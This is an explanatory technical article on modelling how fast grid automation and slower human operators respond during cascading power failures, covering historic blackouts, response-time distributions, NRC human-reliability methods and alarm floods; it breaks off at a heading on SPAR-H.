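# Modelling fast automation and slower human operators in simulations of cascading failure

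## Why does the speed gap between automation and operators matter in a cascade?

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a sequence of failures in which each failure makes further ones more likely. Power grids are the most studied case. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (2017) defines a cascade in a grid as a series of dependent outages that weakens the transmission system step by step. The worst cascades end in blackouts. Nuclear plants, financial markets and computer networks can fail in a similar way.

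Both automatic devices and human operators respond during a cascade. Automatic devices measure a quantity, compare it with a setting and act, often within a fraction of a second. Control room operators have to notice the trouble, work out what it means, choose a remedy and carry it out, which usually takes minutes. A simulation of a cascade has to include both in one model.

### One overloaded line

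A high-voltage grid offers power many parallel routes. When one line drops out, its flow moves at once to the lines that remain, and those lines heat up. Powerlink's *TNSP Operational Line Ratings* (2009) sets out the heat balance that Australian grid companies use. At a steady temperature,

I²R + P_S − P_C − P_R = 0

where I is the current, R the resistance of the conductor, P_S the heat it gains from the sun, P_C the heat that air and wind carry off, and P_R the heat it radiates away. The current enters as a square, so 20% more current means 44% more electrical heating. The temperature doesn't jump, though, because the metal takes time to absorb the heat. As it warms, the conductor expands and sags towards the ground and whatever grows there. A line rating therefore limits current and duration together: a line can carry more than its normal load for a while.

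The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 followed this path, and investigators timed most of the steps. At 03:01 a Swiss 380-kilovolt line flashed over to a tree and disconnected. Several automatic attempts to reconnect it failed, as did a manual attempt at 03:08, according to UCTE (2004), the association of European grid operators at the time. The neighbouring San Bernardino line took on part of the flow and became overloaded. Experts later calculated that it could carry the overload for about 15 minutes. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that the Swiss operators did not know about this 15-minute limit. At 03:11 they telephoned the Italian control centre in Rome and asked it to import 300 megawatts (MW) less. The Italian operators did so within ten minutes, according to Electricity Forum, an industry news site.

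In the Italian blackout, operators had 24 minutes between the first line failure and the second but did not prevent the second, and the whole collapse then took less than three minutes. Henneaux, Kirschen and Labeau (2014) give the exact times in *Methodologies for a dynamic probabilistic risk assessment of the fast cascade*. The second line, like the first, flashed over to a tree, at 03:25:21. Three smaller lines disconnected at 03:25:25, 03:25:26 and 03:25:28, Italy lost its remaining links with the rest of Europe, and the country went dark at 03:28:05.

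### Time available and response time

The Italian timings include two durations that appear in almost every model of operators in a cascade. The time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble until an action would no longer help. The response time runs from that same sign until the operator's action takes effect. The action succeeds only if the response time is shorter than the time available.

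By the experts' calculation, the time available to act ran from 03:01 to about 03:16. The Swiss call came within that time, but Rome's reduction may have arrived as late as 03:21. The line held until 03:25, so the calculation may have been cautious. Alternatively, the reduction may have been too small, or may have come when the conductor was already too hot. The times alone can't separate these explanations, but they do show that an action must be large enough as well as fast enough.

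Operators' thinking time is only part of the delay in redispatch (changing power plants' output to relieve overloaded lines), and it is the only part that better training shortens. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Assessment of Multi-timescale Cascading Outages based on Markovian Tree Search*, divide the delay into three stages. First the computer system collects, analyses and displays data. Then the operators judge and decide. Finally the power plants move to their new output, which they can do only at a limited rate.

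The time available varies too. Wind cools a conductor, and Powerlink notes that wind speed and direction often change substantially over short periods, so the same overload can leave more or less time from one hour to the next. For this reason, models often represent both durations as probability distributions.

An operator with barely enough time also performs worse than one with plenty. *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*, by Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, uses a scale from nuclear safety analysis in which inadequate time makes failure certain and barely adequate time multiplies the chance of error by ten.

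### How fast each part acts

Much of the automation in a grid monitors its electrical frequency (normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America), which reflects how fast the generators turn. If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, arranges the responses by time. The energy stored in spinning generators slows the fall first. In primary control, governors, which regulate the generators' speed, then raise output and stop the fall, but they don't bring the frequency back to normal. Secondary control restores it through a central computer and some manual adjustment by dispatchers. Tertiary control puts reserves in place for the next problem.

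| Process | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governors begin to adjust generator output | Milliseconds to seconds | NERC |
| Relays disconnect customers when frequency falls too low | Fractions of a second to seconds | NERC |
| A chain of relay actions runs its course | Several seconds | Yao and colleagues |
| Inertia slows the change in frequency | 0–12 seconds | NERC |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | NERC |
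| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | NERC |
| Overloaded line reaches its limit (Italy, 2003) | About 15 minutes | UCTE |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | NERC |
| Operators restore a secure state after a failure | 30 minutes at most | Wang and colleagues |

Inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid, have no spinning mass that responds by itself. NERC notes that they can imitate inertia through sensing and control, with varying success, so that function falls in the 0–12 second band. Other sources use slightly different bands. EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System* puts primary control at 15–30 seconds, secondary at 200 seconds and tertiary at 15 minutes. In its scheme, only tertiary control waits for an operator's request.

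On either scale, operators start acting at around one minute and do most of their work after ten. An overloaded line may last about ten minutes before it fails, so operators sometimes act in time.

The 30-minute limit in the last row may be too long. Wang and colleagues cite it in their account of the September 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California, which a single 500-kilovolt line set off. The whole disturbance lasted 11 minutes, so operators could have acted well within the limit and still finished after the power went out.

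### The slow phase and the fast phase

Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen (2013), in *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, divide a blackout into a slow early stage and a fast one, with operators and automatic actions playing different roles in each. They assess the effects of ineffective operator responses in the early stage and the reliability of automatic protection schemes during the fast dynamic events.

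Henneaux and colleagues attribute the slow phase to the N-1 rule, which grid companies follow and which requires the system to survive the loss of any single element. The first failure therefore doesn't bring the grid down, but it leaves other lines carrying more power. Events in this phase are minutes to hours apart, so operators may have time to make corrections before the next failure. If enough further elements fail, the grid becomes electrically unstable and the fast phase begins. Events then follow one another at intervals of milliseconds to tens of seconds, which is too fast for operators to respond, so only automation can still change the outcome.

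In the North American blackout of August 2003, the slow phase lasted about two hours and the fast phase seven minutes. Wang and colleagues put the first failure of a major line in Ohio at 14:02, and Henneaux and colleagues date the start of the fast phase to 16:05:55. The local utility's alarm system was out of order for most of the slow phase. About a thousand events occurred in the last two and a half minutes of the fast phase.

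The boundary between the phases is less sharp than in the definitions. Within those seven minutes, three minutes passed between the loss of one major line and the next. The two papers also disagree about what split the grid into separate islands near the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the split to operators, while Henneaux and colleagues attribute it to automatic relays. It was probably the relays, given how fast events moved in those final minutes.

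It is harder to say how often operators get a slow phase to work with. According to slides from an engineers' working group (NASPI, 2016), more than half of blackouts involved many cascading elements and progressed slowly. But the slow phase can be short. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* describes the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 as a cascade that lasted a minute and a half.

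A slow phase also helps only if operators recognise it, because otherwise their response never starts. In the Balkan blackout of June 2024, ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025) puts the first line failure at 12:09:16 and the second at 12:21:33. Voltage had collapsed across four countries by about 12:24, according to ACER, the EU agency of energy regulators. Operators had about twelve minutes between the two line failures, and *ENTSO-e publishes final report on the June 21. 2024. Incident* (2025), from Montenegro's grid company CGES, lists among the causes that operators in the region did not detect the weakness in that time.

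### Automation spreads cascades and stops them

More and faster automation won't necessarily stop a cascade, because most automatic devices in a grid protect only a single line or generator. They do this by disconnecting it, which can make matters worse for the rest of the grid. Henneaux and colleagues point out that only a few kinds of device protect the system as a whole, chiefly the relays that perform load shedding (disconnecting some customers on purpose to save the rest).

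A distance relay, for example, divides the voltage at its end of a line by the current. A low result normally means there is a short circuit on the line, but very heavy flow at low voltage also produces one. In August 2003, three 345-kilovolt lines disconnected for this reason between 16:05:57 and 16:09:06, although none of them had a fault.

In the last three minutes before Italy's grid collapsed, some automatic devices reduced the power shortage while others made it worse. The country was short of about 6,650 MW when it separated from the European grid. Automatic devices disconnected 3,220 MW of pumps and 7,710 MW of customers, considerably more than the shortage. But power plants with a combined output of about 7,530 MW also disconnected as the frequency fell, many of them through their own protection, so the country was still short of power.

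Three years later, load shedding prevented the kind of collapse that it had failed to stop in Italy. On 4 November 2006, a cascade split the European grid into three parts, leaving the western part about 8,940 MW short. Load shedding removed around 17,000 MW of demand, and all but one of the large power plants stayed connected because their relays would act only at a much lower frequency. The western area's shortage was also easier to handle, at about 5% of its generation compared with nearly a quarter of demand in Italy.

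Operators can also spread a cascade. Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues, writing for an engineering task force, say that a cascade can spread through devices that react to earlier events, correctly or not, and through people who take the wrong action or none. The fast phase of the 2006 cascade began with a manual switching operation at a German substation, and the first line disconnected two seconds later.

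Even when load shedding works, an earlier correction by operators is usually better. Yao and colleagues suggest weighting emergency load losses at, for example, 100 times the unit cost of ordinary dispatch measures.

### What a simulation produces, and why it needs a clock

A basic cascade simulation removes one or more elements from a model grid, recalculates the flows, removes whatever is now beyond its limits, and repeats until nothing more fails. The result is a sequence of failures. Repeating the exercise from many starting points, with chance deciding some of the steps, shows how frequently each sequence occurs and how severe it is. (Frequency in this sense has nothing to do with the 50 or 60 cycles a second.) Yao and colleagues combine the two into a single figure for risk:

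R = C₀ + Σ Pr(i) C(i) + Σ Pr(i) Pr(j | i) C(i, j) + …

C₀ is the cost immediately after the initial failure, Pr(i) is the probability that element i fails next, and Pr(j | i) is the probability that j fails once i has failed. Each later C is the cost added at that point in the sequence. "i then j" and "j then i" count as different sequences because operators or automatic devices may have acted between the two failures.

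Severity can be measured in several ways. The number of failed lines measures damage to the network, and megawatts of lost demand measure the size of the blackout at one moment. Energy not supplied, the electricity that customers wanted but did not receive, also accounts for duration: losing 1,000 MW for half an hour leaves 500 megawatt-hours unsupplied, and losing it for 18 hours leaves 18,000. An average over many runs can mislead on any of these measures. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, found that large blackouts have historically carried more total risk than medium ones, though they are rarer. A simulated operator who prevents many small blackouts but no large ones may therefore reduce total risk only slightly.

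A simulation can reproduce all of this without representing real time. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid* (2016) identifies a "latent period" early in a cascade, when the grid still serves at least 95% of demand and an operator might still intervene. However, the model measures this period in steps, and five steps could represent forty minutes or ten seconds. Wang and colleagues likewise divide time into slots that hold at most one failure each, which preserves the order of failures but not the intervals between them. Older grid models, as Yao and colleagues observe, calculate the best possible redispatch and apply it instantly, so the simulated operators have a response time of zero.

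A simulation needs a clock, but the clock must also cover the right phase of the cascade. In *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017), every simulated cascade ended within about 10 seconds, too fast for any operator to take part. *Less is More* (2019) instead models the slow disconnection of overheated lines. It omits the electrical disturbances between stages on the grounds that they last only seconds to a few minutes and cannot overheat a line.

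To compare response time with the time available, a model must estimate both in the same units. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* describes a simulator that estimates how long each overloaded line has before it disconnects, and gives the operator a range of responses from doing nothing to making the best available correction. However, its worked example of a cascade models only real power flows, so it would not capture a voltage collapse like the one in the Balkans.

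## How is an operator's response time written into a model?

A model that includes an operator needs a rule for when the operator's action takes effect. The rule can be as simple as a fixed delay, such as ten minutes after the alarm. Several things have to happen in those ten minutes, each with its own causes of delay, so it helps to separate them before choosing a number.

### The parts of a response

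An operator has to detect the trouble, diagnose it, decide on a remedy, communicate with anyone else who must act, and execute the remedy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses almost the same five functions in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), a framework for estimating how often people fail at safety tasks. Its timing formula has only two terms, however:

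T_R = T_cog + T_exe

T_R is the time required, T_cog is the cognition time, which combines detection, diagnosis and decision, and T_exe is the execution time. Communication has no separate term, so analysts must add the time that separate teams need to coordinate. The NRC warns that this coordination time may be the most important source of uncertainty in complex scenarios. A model of the Italian blackout with one operator and a ten-minute delay would have ended the response at the Swiss telephone call, up to ten minutes before Rome had reduced its imports.

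Execution can also take longer than everything before it. In one NRC example, operators must cool a reactor by 250 °F at no more than 100 °F an hour. That takes at least two and a half hours, however quickly they decide.

The time available, T_A, needs a similar calculation:

T_A = T_window − T_cue

T_window runs from the start of the event to the last moment at which the action helps, and T_cue is the time before operators receive a usable sign. A broken alarm system, like the Ohio utility's in August 2003, lengthens T_cue and leaves less time for the response. The NRC's later and more practical guide, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), ends T_cue when operators acknowledge the sign, a little later than in the general framework. T_R should then exclude the time operators take to acknowledge the sign, or the model will count that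 time twice.

*Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis* (Suh, Kim and Park, 2021) divides the response differently for nuclear accidents that have already damaged the reactor core. It treats diagnosis and decision as one step, then adds the time needed to carry out the strategy, verify that it worked and, where necessary, bring in portable equipment.

Merging the stages of an operator's response into a single delay makes a model easier to build, because an observer can time an operator's first control action more easily than the moment they understood the situation. But the model then can't show the effect of a clearer alarm display or a faster telephone link.

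### Ways to represent the delay

The formulas below all give P(T_R > t), the probability that the operator's action has not taken effect by time t.

Older grid models with instant redispatch assume **no delay** (T_R = 0). A model without an operator makes the opposite assumption, T_R = ∞. If the operator's action helps, the real outcome lies between these two, so running both cases shows the largest effect operators could have.

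A **fixed delay** sets the operator's response time, T_R, to a constant d. The probability that the operator has not yet responded is 1 before time d and 0 afterwards. If d is 10 minutes, the operator always fails when 9.9 minutes are available and always succeeds when 10.1 are. A small change in the network can therefore be enough to prevent a blackout in the simulation.

**An exponential delay.**

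P(T_R > t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which responses finish, and the median response time is 0.69/λ. The operator has the same chance of finishing in the next minute however long the work has already taken, so the simulation doesn't have to record when the operator started. This distribution describes diagnosis poorly, though, because its most likely completion time is zero.

**A lognormal delay.** The logarithm of T_R follows a normal distribution:

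P(T_R > t) = 1 − Φ[(ln t − ln m) / σ]

where m is the median, σ the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ the cumulative standard normal distribution. Very fast responses are rare, most crews finish near the median, and a few take much longer. With a median of 10 minutes and σ = 0.6, about two-thirds of responses take between 5.5 and 18 minutes.

The best evidence for a lognormal distribution of response times comes from nuclear control rooms. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted exponential, Weibull, lognormal and truncated normal distributions to operators' completion times. The lognormal fitted best, so the NRC recommends it. It may not fit grid control rooms equally well, but its long tail of slow crews seems likely to appear there too.

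Some delays have a part that hardly varies, such as the time a computer takes to update a display. Adding a constant c to a lognormal delay ensures that no response finishes before c. Suh and colleagues use this shifted form when they have an assumed time but no distribution for it.

**A delay that depends on the system's state.** The completion rate λ can change as the cascade develops:

P(T_R > t) = exp[−∫₀ᵗ λ(x(s)) ds]

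where x(s) is the state of the system at time s, for example the number of active alarms. If λ is constant, this becomes the exponential formula. Suppose that the median is 10 minutes and that new failures halve the completion rate after the first 10. The chance that the operator still hasn't acted at 30 minutes rises from 12.5% to 25%. Slow action allows more failures, which slow the operator further, and none of the simpler forms can reproduce that feedback. A modeller has to choose the function λ(x), however, and a wrong choice can create a feedback that real control rooms don't have.

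In a lognormal model, the median can depend on the state in the same way. According to cognitive studies cited by the NRC, interruptions lengthen a task by 30–100%, not counting the interruption itself. Interruptions would then raise a 10-minute median to 13–20 minutes.

### The probability of acting too late

If the time available is a fixed window of length w, the operator is late whenever T_R exceeds w:

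P(late) = P(T_R > w) = 1 − F_R(w)

F_R(w) is the probability of finishing by time w, so each of the formulas above gives the answer once w replaces t.

This example uses an invented operator whose median response time is 10 minutes. The three windows roughly match durations from real grids: 1.5 minutes is the length of the 2025 Iberian cascade, 15 minutes is the calculated limit for the overloaded Swiss line in 2003, and 30 minutes is the limit for restoring a secure state after a failure. If the delay is lognormal with σ = 0.6, the probability that the operator misses the 15-minute window is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (ln 15 − ln 10)/0.6 ≈ 0.68, which is about 25%.

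| Delay in the model | Late for 1.5 minutes | Late for 15 minutes | Late for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 10 minutes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Exponential, median 10 minutes | 90% | 35% | 12.5% |
| Lognormal, median 10 minutes, σ = 0.6 | Over 99.9% | 25% | 3% |
| Lognormal, median 10 minutes, σ = 0.28 | Almost 100% | 7% | 0.004% |

An operator modelled with a fixed delay never misses the 15-minute window, but one modelled with a lognormal delay with σ = 0.6 misses it one time in four. Both delays have the same median, so calibrating a model to the typical response time doesn't determine how often operators are late. The exponential delay lets one operator in ten finish within 90 seconds, which is hard to believe if the task includes a diagnosis. How often operators miss the 30-minute window depends mostly on σ, and reducing it from 0.6 to 0.28 makes lateness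 roughly 770 times rarer.

State dependence also affects the chance of missing the 15-minute window. If interruptions raise the median response time to between 13 and 20 minutes and σ stays at 0.6, that chance rises from 25% to between 41% and 68%.

The window itself is usually uncertain too. In a nuclear plant, for example, a pipe break may be larger or smaller than the analyst assumed. To include this, take each possible window t, multiply its probability density f_A(t) by the chance that the operator needs longer than t, and add up the results:

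P(late) = ∫₀^∞ P(T_R > t | T_A = t) f_A(t) dt

If the response time doesn't depend on the window, the condition drops out:

P(late) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F_R(t)] f_A(t) dt

When both times are lognormal, the integral has a simple solution. The operator is late if ln T_R − ln T_A is greater than zero. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, and their variances add, so

P(late) = 1 − Φ[(ln m_A − ln m_R) / √(σ_R² + σ_A²)]

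where m_A and m_R are the medians of the time available and the time required, and σ_A and σ_R their log standard deviations. In the illustrative example with σ_R = 0.6, giving the window a σ_A of 0.3 raises the chance of lateness from 25% to 27% for a median window of 15 minutes, and from 3% to 5% for one of 30 minutes. The proportional change is larger where lateness is rare, because lateness there requires an unusually slow operator or an unusually short window.

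The NRC gives an example with less variation. The time operators need has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24, and the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times are lognormal, operators are late 0.29% of the time. If the time available is fixed at 30 minutes, this falls to 0.013%. If it instead follows a Weibull distribution with the same median and 95th percentile, operators are late 2.5% of the time, because the Weibull distribution gives more weight to short times.

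The NRC concludes that assuming a fixed time window underestimates the chance that operators respond too late, which is true when they usually have enough time. When they usually don't, as with the 1.5-minute window, allowing for uncertainty about the window slightly lowers the calculated chance of a late response.

### Time-reliability curves

A graph of 1 − F_R(w) against w, called a time-reliability curve, shows how the probability of failure falls as the operator gets more time. In older nuclear risk studies, an analyst estimated the window and read the probability of failure from such a curve. Idaho National Laboratory's *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (2014) discusses two traditional methods that deal with timing, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) and Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR).

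The main objection is that extra time doesn't correct every error. The curve for the illustrative operator with σ = 0.6 falls to about 0.14% after one hour and to about 1 in 60,000 after two, but an operator who has misread the situation may still be wrong about it two hours later. The NRC cites experiments in which people who already had enough time made no fewer errors when given far more. It accepts that spare time gives people a chance to notice and correct a mistake, but not that they necessarily will.

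A generic curve also omits the reasons for failure. Two control rooms with the same time window get the same probability, even if one has clear instruments and the other has conflicting ones. Suh and colleagues add that HCR and its successor concentrate on thinking before core damage in a nuclear accident. The work that Suh and colleagues study includes moving equipment and coordinating several teams, and its deadline is uncertain.

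These objections are weaker for short windows, where people fail mainly because they run out of time, so a curve based on observed crews is a reasonable tool there. Analysts go wrong when they extend the curve to long windows and treat the tiny probabilities at its far end as the total chance of human failure.

### How IDHEAS-ECA keeps lateness separate

IDHEAS-ECA keeps the late-action calculation but makes it only one of two terms:

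P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

P is the human error probability, the estimated chance that operators fail at the task. P_t is the probability that operators working at a normal pace need more time than they have. P_c is the probability that they make some other error, such as missing a cue or choosing the wrong action, despite having enough time. Analysts calculate P_c by multiplying basic error rates by factors for conditions such as stress. Time pressure is included in P_c because people who have enough time can still make mistakes if they feel rushed.

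Suppose, again for illustration, that P_c is 5%. With the 15-minute window, P_t is 25% and the total is about 29%, so faster responses would help most. With the 30-minute window, P_t is 3% and the total is about 8%, so training or better displays may do more. A longer window can't bring the total below 5% unless the extra time also lets operators correct their errors.

To calculate P_t, an analyst estimates a distribution for each time. For the time required, the NRC suggests two ways:

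- Estimate two points, such as the times by which 50% and 95% of crews would finish, and fit a distribution to them.
- Take a single estimate as the median and use a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.28, the value that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived from control room data. If the estimate is a cautious one that 95% of crews would meet, divide it by 1.585 to get the median.

The method's software accepts a single number for the time available but not for the time required. One NRC application, for a confined-space scenario, compares a normal distribution of response times with a fixed limit of 60 seconds. The NRC has no preferred distribution for the time available, but it suggests starting with a lognormal one and using normal, Weibull and gamma distributions as checks.

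The two methods for estimating the time required can give very different values of P_t. In the NRC's example, the estimates of 20 and 24 minutes imply a σ of 0.11, less than half the default of 0.28. Using the default instead raises P_t from 0.29% to about 8.5%. The NRC warns that people tend to underestimate how long complex tasks take, and it recommends asking about the slowest crews as well as the average. It also says 0.28 may be too low for work outside the control room, where travel and access add variation.

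The evidence for choosing these distributions is still limited. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) develops guidance from research data and expert knowledge. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a related two-and-a-half-hour workshop in which six experts discussed how to estimate the two times but did not supply numerical values.

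Another limitation is that IDHEAS-G treats P_t and P_c as independent, although a wrong diagnosis takes time to correct and can therefore make an operator late. If the observed response times include crews that made and corrected mistakes, the effects of some mistakes are counted in both terms. Crews in a simulator may also have hurried, so their times may not represent a normal pace.

### Why one slow part often means another

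A modeller who gives each part of an operator's response its own distribution also has to decide whether the parts vary together. They probably often do, since a tired crew at four in the morning may be slow to notice an alarm, diagnose it and communicate by telephone. An unfamiliar scenario or a shortage of staff can also lengthen several parts of the response.

For two parts with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ,

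Var(T₁ + T₂) = s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂

Setting ρ to zero treats the parts as independent, so slow and fast parts tend to cancel out. If the true correlation is positive, the modelled total delay then varies less than it should.

Suppose each of the five parts has a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 minutes and σ = 0.6. If one common factor speeds them up or slows them down together, their total has a median of 10 minutes and σ = 0.6, as in the earlier example. The response then misses the 15-minute window 25% of the time and the 30-minute window 3% of the time. If the five parts are independent, those figures fall to about 17% and less than 0.1%. The average response time is 12 minutes in both cases, but very slow responses almost disappear when the parts are independent.

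Sampling the time of each step independently can understate the variation between crews, especially when a model divides the work into many steps. *Operator timing of task level primitives* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations that represent an operator through individual actions and the time each one takes. If twenty similar steps vary independently, the relative variation of their total is about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single step, so all the simulated crews finish at nearly the same time. One remedy is to draw a factor for each crew at the start of a run and multiply all of its step times by it, while keeping some independent variation in each step. This requires data on whole crews across several tasks, because the correlation between a crew's step times can't be estimated from steps timed in isolation.

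Delays also carry over from one action to the next. The NRC reports that some crews worked efficiently and had more time for later actions, while others fell behind and had less. A consistently slow crew therefore has less time for its second task and is also expected to take longer to respond.

Another line failure can also move the time required and the time available in opposite directions, because the operator has more alarms to read and the remaining lines may have less time before they overheat. The late-action integral without the condition ignores this connection. For two lognormal times whose logarithms have correlation ρ, the denominator in the earlier formula becomes √(σ_R² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Rσ_A). In the illustrative case with a median window of 30 minutes, σ_R = 0.6 and σ_A = 0.3, a correlation of −0.5 raises the chance of acting late from 5% to about 8%.

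## How do models represent alarm floods, lost awareness and taking over from automation?

A response-time distribution describes an operator who receives one alarm and deals with it. In a real cascade, more alarms arrive while the operator is still working on the first, or the important alarm never arrives. A model can represent these problems as a longer delay, a higher probability of error or an operator's mistaken picture of the system, and the choice affects which cascades the model produces.

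### Alarm floods

Most of the benchmarks for alarm systems come from ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of an equipment users' guide known as Publication 191. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both to define an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Seven alarms in ten minutes therefore count as a flood if the rate is falling from twelve, but not if it is rising from two. A simulation using this definition has to record whether a flood has already begun.

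The automation company ABB summarises EEMUA's benchmark for a major plant upset as fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. Emerson, another automation company, lists a target of less than 1% of the time in alarm flood and recommends action if the figure exceeds 5%.

Many control rooms have been far from these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with figures from several industries. The power sector averaged 2,000 alarms a day against a recommended 144, and its peak was 350 in ten minutes against a recommended 10. Even spread evenly over the day, 2,000 alarms would come to about 14 every ten minutes, which is a flood.

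### The operator as a queue

The simplest model of a flood is a queue, in which alarms wait until the operator deals with them one at a time. If a alarms arrive each minute and the operator handles h, with a greater than h, the number waiting after t minutes is

Q(t) = (a − h)t

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds per alarm and 10 alarms arrive every minute for 10 minutes. In that time the operator handles 20 of the 100 alarms, leaving 80, or another 40 minutes of work. If the operator takes the alarms in order, one that arrives at minute 3 waits until about minute 15. Any alarm that arrives after about 3 minutes 45 seconds waits more than 15 minutes, the calculated limit for the Swiss line in 2003. At the power sector's peak of 350 alarms in 10 minutes, the backlog would be 330 alarms, or 2 hours 45 minutes of work.

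Waiting times rise steeply even before the operator falls behind. If alarms arrive at random and each takes s seconds, the long-run average wait is

W = ρs / [2(1 − ρ)]

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that alarms take up. At 10 alarms in ten minutes, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 15 seconds. At 18 alarms, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is 2 minutes 15 seconds. At 20, the queue has no stable length. The calculation assumes that the operator does nothing but handle alarms. An operator who also spends half the time on other work reaches that limit at 10 alarms in ten minutes, the usual threshold for a flood.

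Prioritising alarms changes which ones wait. Emerson's target mix is about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. In the flood of 100 alarms, 20 would then be high or medium, as many as the operator can handle in ten minutes. If these arrive evenly, the operator can deal with each one almost immediately, and the 80 alarms left in the queue at the end are all low priority. This works only if engineers use the higher priorities sparingly. If 15% of alarms were high priority and 25% medium, the shares above which Emerson recommends action, 40 would be high or medium, and the operator could still handle only 20 of them in the ten minutes.

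Grouping alarms shortens the queue. If software merges every five alarms with a common cause into one message, two messages arrive per minute and the operator can just keep up. But a message that covers five devices may take longer to understand. If each message takes one minute, ten remain after ten minutes, which is ten minutes of work instead of the forty left without grouping. The software could also put an unrelated failure into the group, where the operator may miss it.

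Real operators look for patterns, check overview displays and follow up telephone calls rather than working through a list from top to bottom, and one well-chosen alarm may explain fifty others. The US National Institutes of Health warn in *Alarm Management* (2022) that overwhelmed operators miss or ignore important alarms, and ABB notes that in extreme cases they may more or less ignore the whole alarm system. Poor equipment also contributes. According to Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, operators are more likely to clear an alarm before they recognise it if a single circuit acknowledges all alarms.

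A plain queue can therefore understate operators' performance, by delaying a skilled operator who spots the cause early, or overstate it, by ensuring that every alarm eventually gets attention. A modeller can correct the second error by giving each waiting alarm a chance of disappearing unread.

The number of alarms is also an imperfect measure of operators' workload, because one faulty sensor can produce many repeats. Hills compared two companies' alarm records with industry standards and found that high-frequency alarms distort performance measurements.

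### Losing track of the system

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator can lack it even when the alarm queue is short. In Ohio in August 2003 the alarm system wasn't working, so a queue model would show an operator with nothing to do while the grid failed. According to Wang and colleagues, the operators had other evidence, but they took no action when voltage dipped and dismissed a call from a neighbouring company about the loss of a shared 345-kilovolt line.

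To represent lost awareness, a simulation can track both the grid's actual state, x(t), and the state the operator believes it to be in, x̂(t). The simulated operator chooses an action based on x̂(t), and the simulation applies it to x(t). Alarms, displays and telephone calls update x̂(t), but may do so late or incorrectly. Nuclear researchers have developed this idea much further in their simulations of crews.

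Each part of situation awareness can fail separately. An operator who misses an alarm believes that a disconnected line is still in service. An operator who sees the alarm but misreads it may look for a faulty sensor instead of an overload. An operator who understands the overload may still misjudge the time left, as the Swiss operators may have done in 2003.

Reducing the number of alarms may shorten the operator's queue but also make the operator less aware of the system's state. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that following EEMUA's recommendations can mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude, and that organisations struggle to do this while maintaining situation awareness. In a model that only counts waiting alarms, every cut would appear to be an improvement, even if it reduced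 the operator's awareness.

Operators can also lose awareness when very little is happening. Whaley and colleagues report that people are bad at long monitoring tasks and that their performance typically drops after about 30 continuous minutes. This matters for automated systems because operators spend more of their shift monitoring when the automation works well.

One way to model this is to let the operator check the system less often as quiet time accumulates. If the interval between checks grows from one minute to five, the average time to detect a failure without an alarm rises from 30 seconds to two and a half minutes, assuming the failure occurs at a random moment. A modeller can use the 30-minute figure to decide when to start lengthening the interval, but not by how much.

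### Taking over from automation

Automated driving is a simpler case of a person returning to control after a period of watching. The takeover delay is the time a driver needs to resume control after the automation hands over or fails. Researchers can measure it in a driving simulator, where the car drives itself while the participant watches the road or does something else, then receives a signal to take over. The measured delay may end when the participant's hands reach the wheel, or when the participant first deliberately brakes or steers. These endpoints give different delays for the same driver, and neither shows whether the driver has understood the traffic.

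A traffic simulation can draw a takeover delay for each car from a distribution. Until the delay ends, the car follows a fallback rule, such as braking gently. A model of a human driver then controls the car.

Suppose the delay is lognormal with a median of 3 seconds and σ = 0.5, and the car holds a speed of 30 metres per second. The median driver covers 90 metres before taking control, while the slowest 5% cover more than 200 metres. The slowest drivers probably matter most for collisions, but a small experiment provides little data on them. A random sample of 30 drivers has a 74% chance of including nobody from the slowest 1%.

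Modellers can't apply these driver takeover times to grid operators. A driver can see most of the danger through the windscreen, has few possible responses and controls a car that reacts almost at once, whereas a grid operator monitors a distant network through instruments, may need another company's agreement and then has to wait for power plants to change their output. Using a 3-second median would make the operator in the earlier examples practically certain to meet a 15-minute deadline.

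The delay also starts differently. In driving experiments, it usually starts with a request to take over. Grid relays normally act without handing anything over, so operators may first have to discover that the automation has acted.

### How SPAR-H calculates human error

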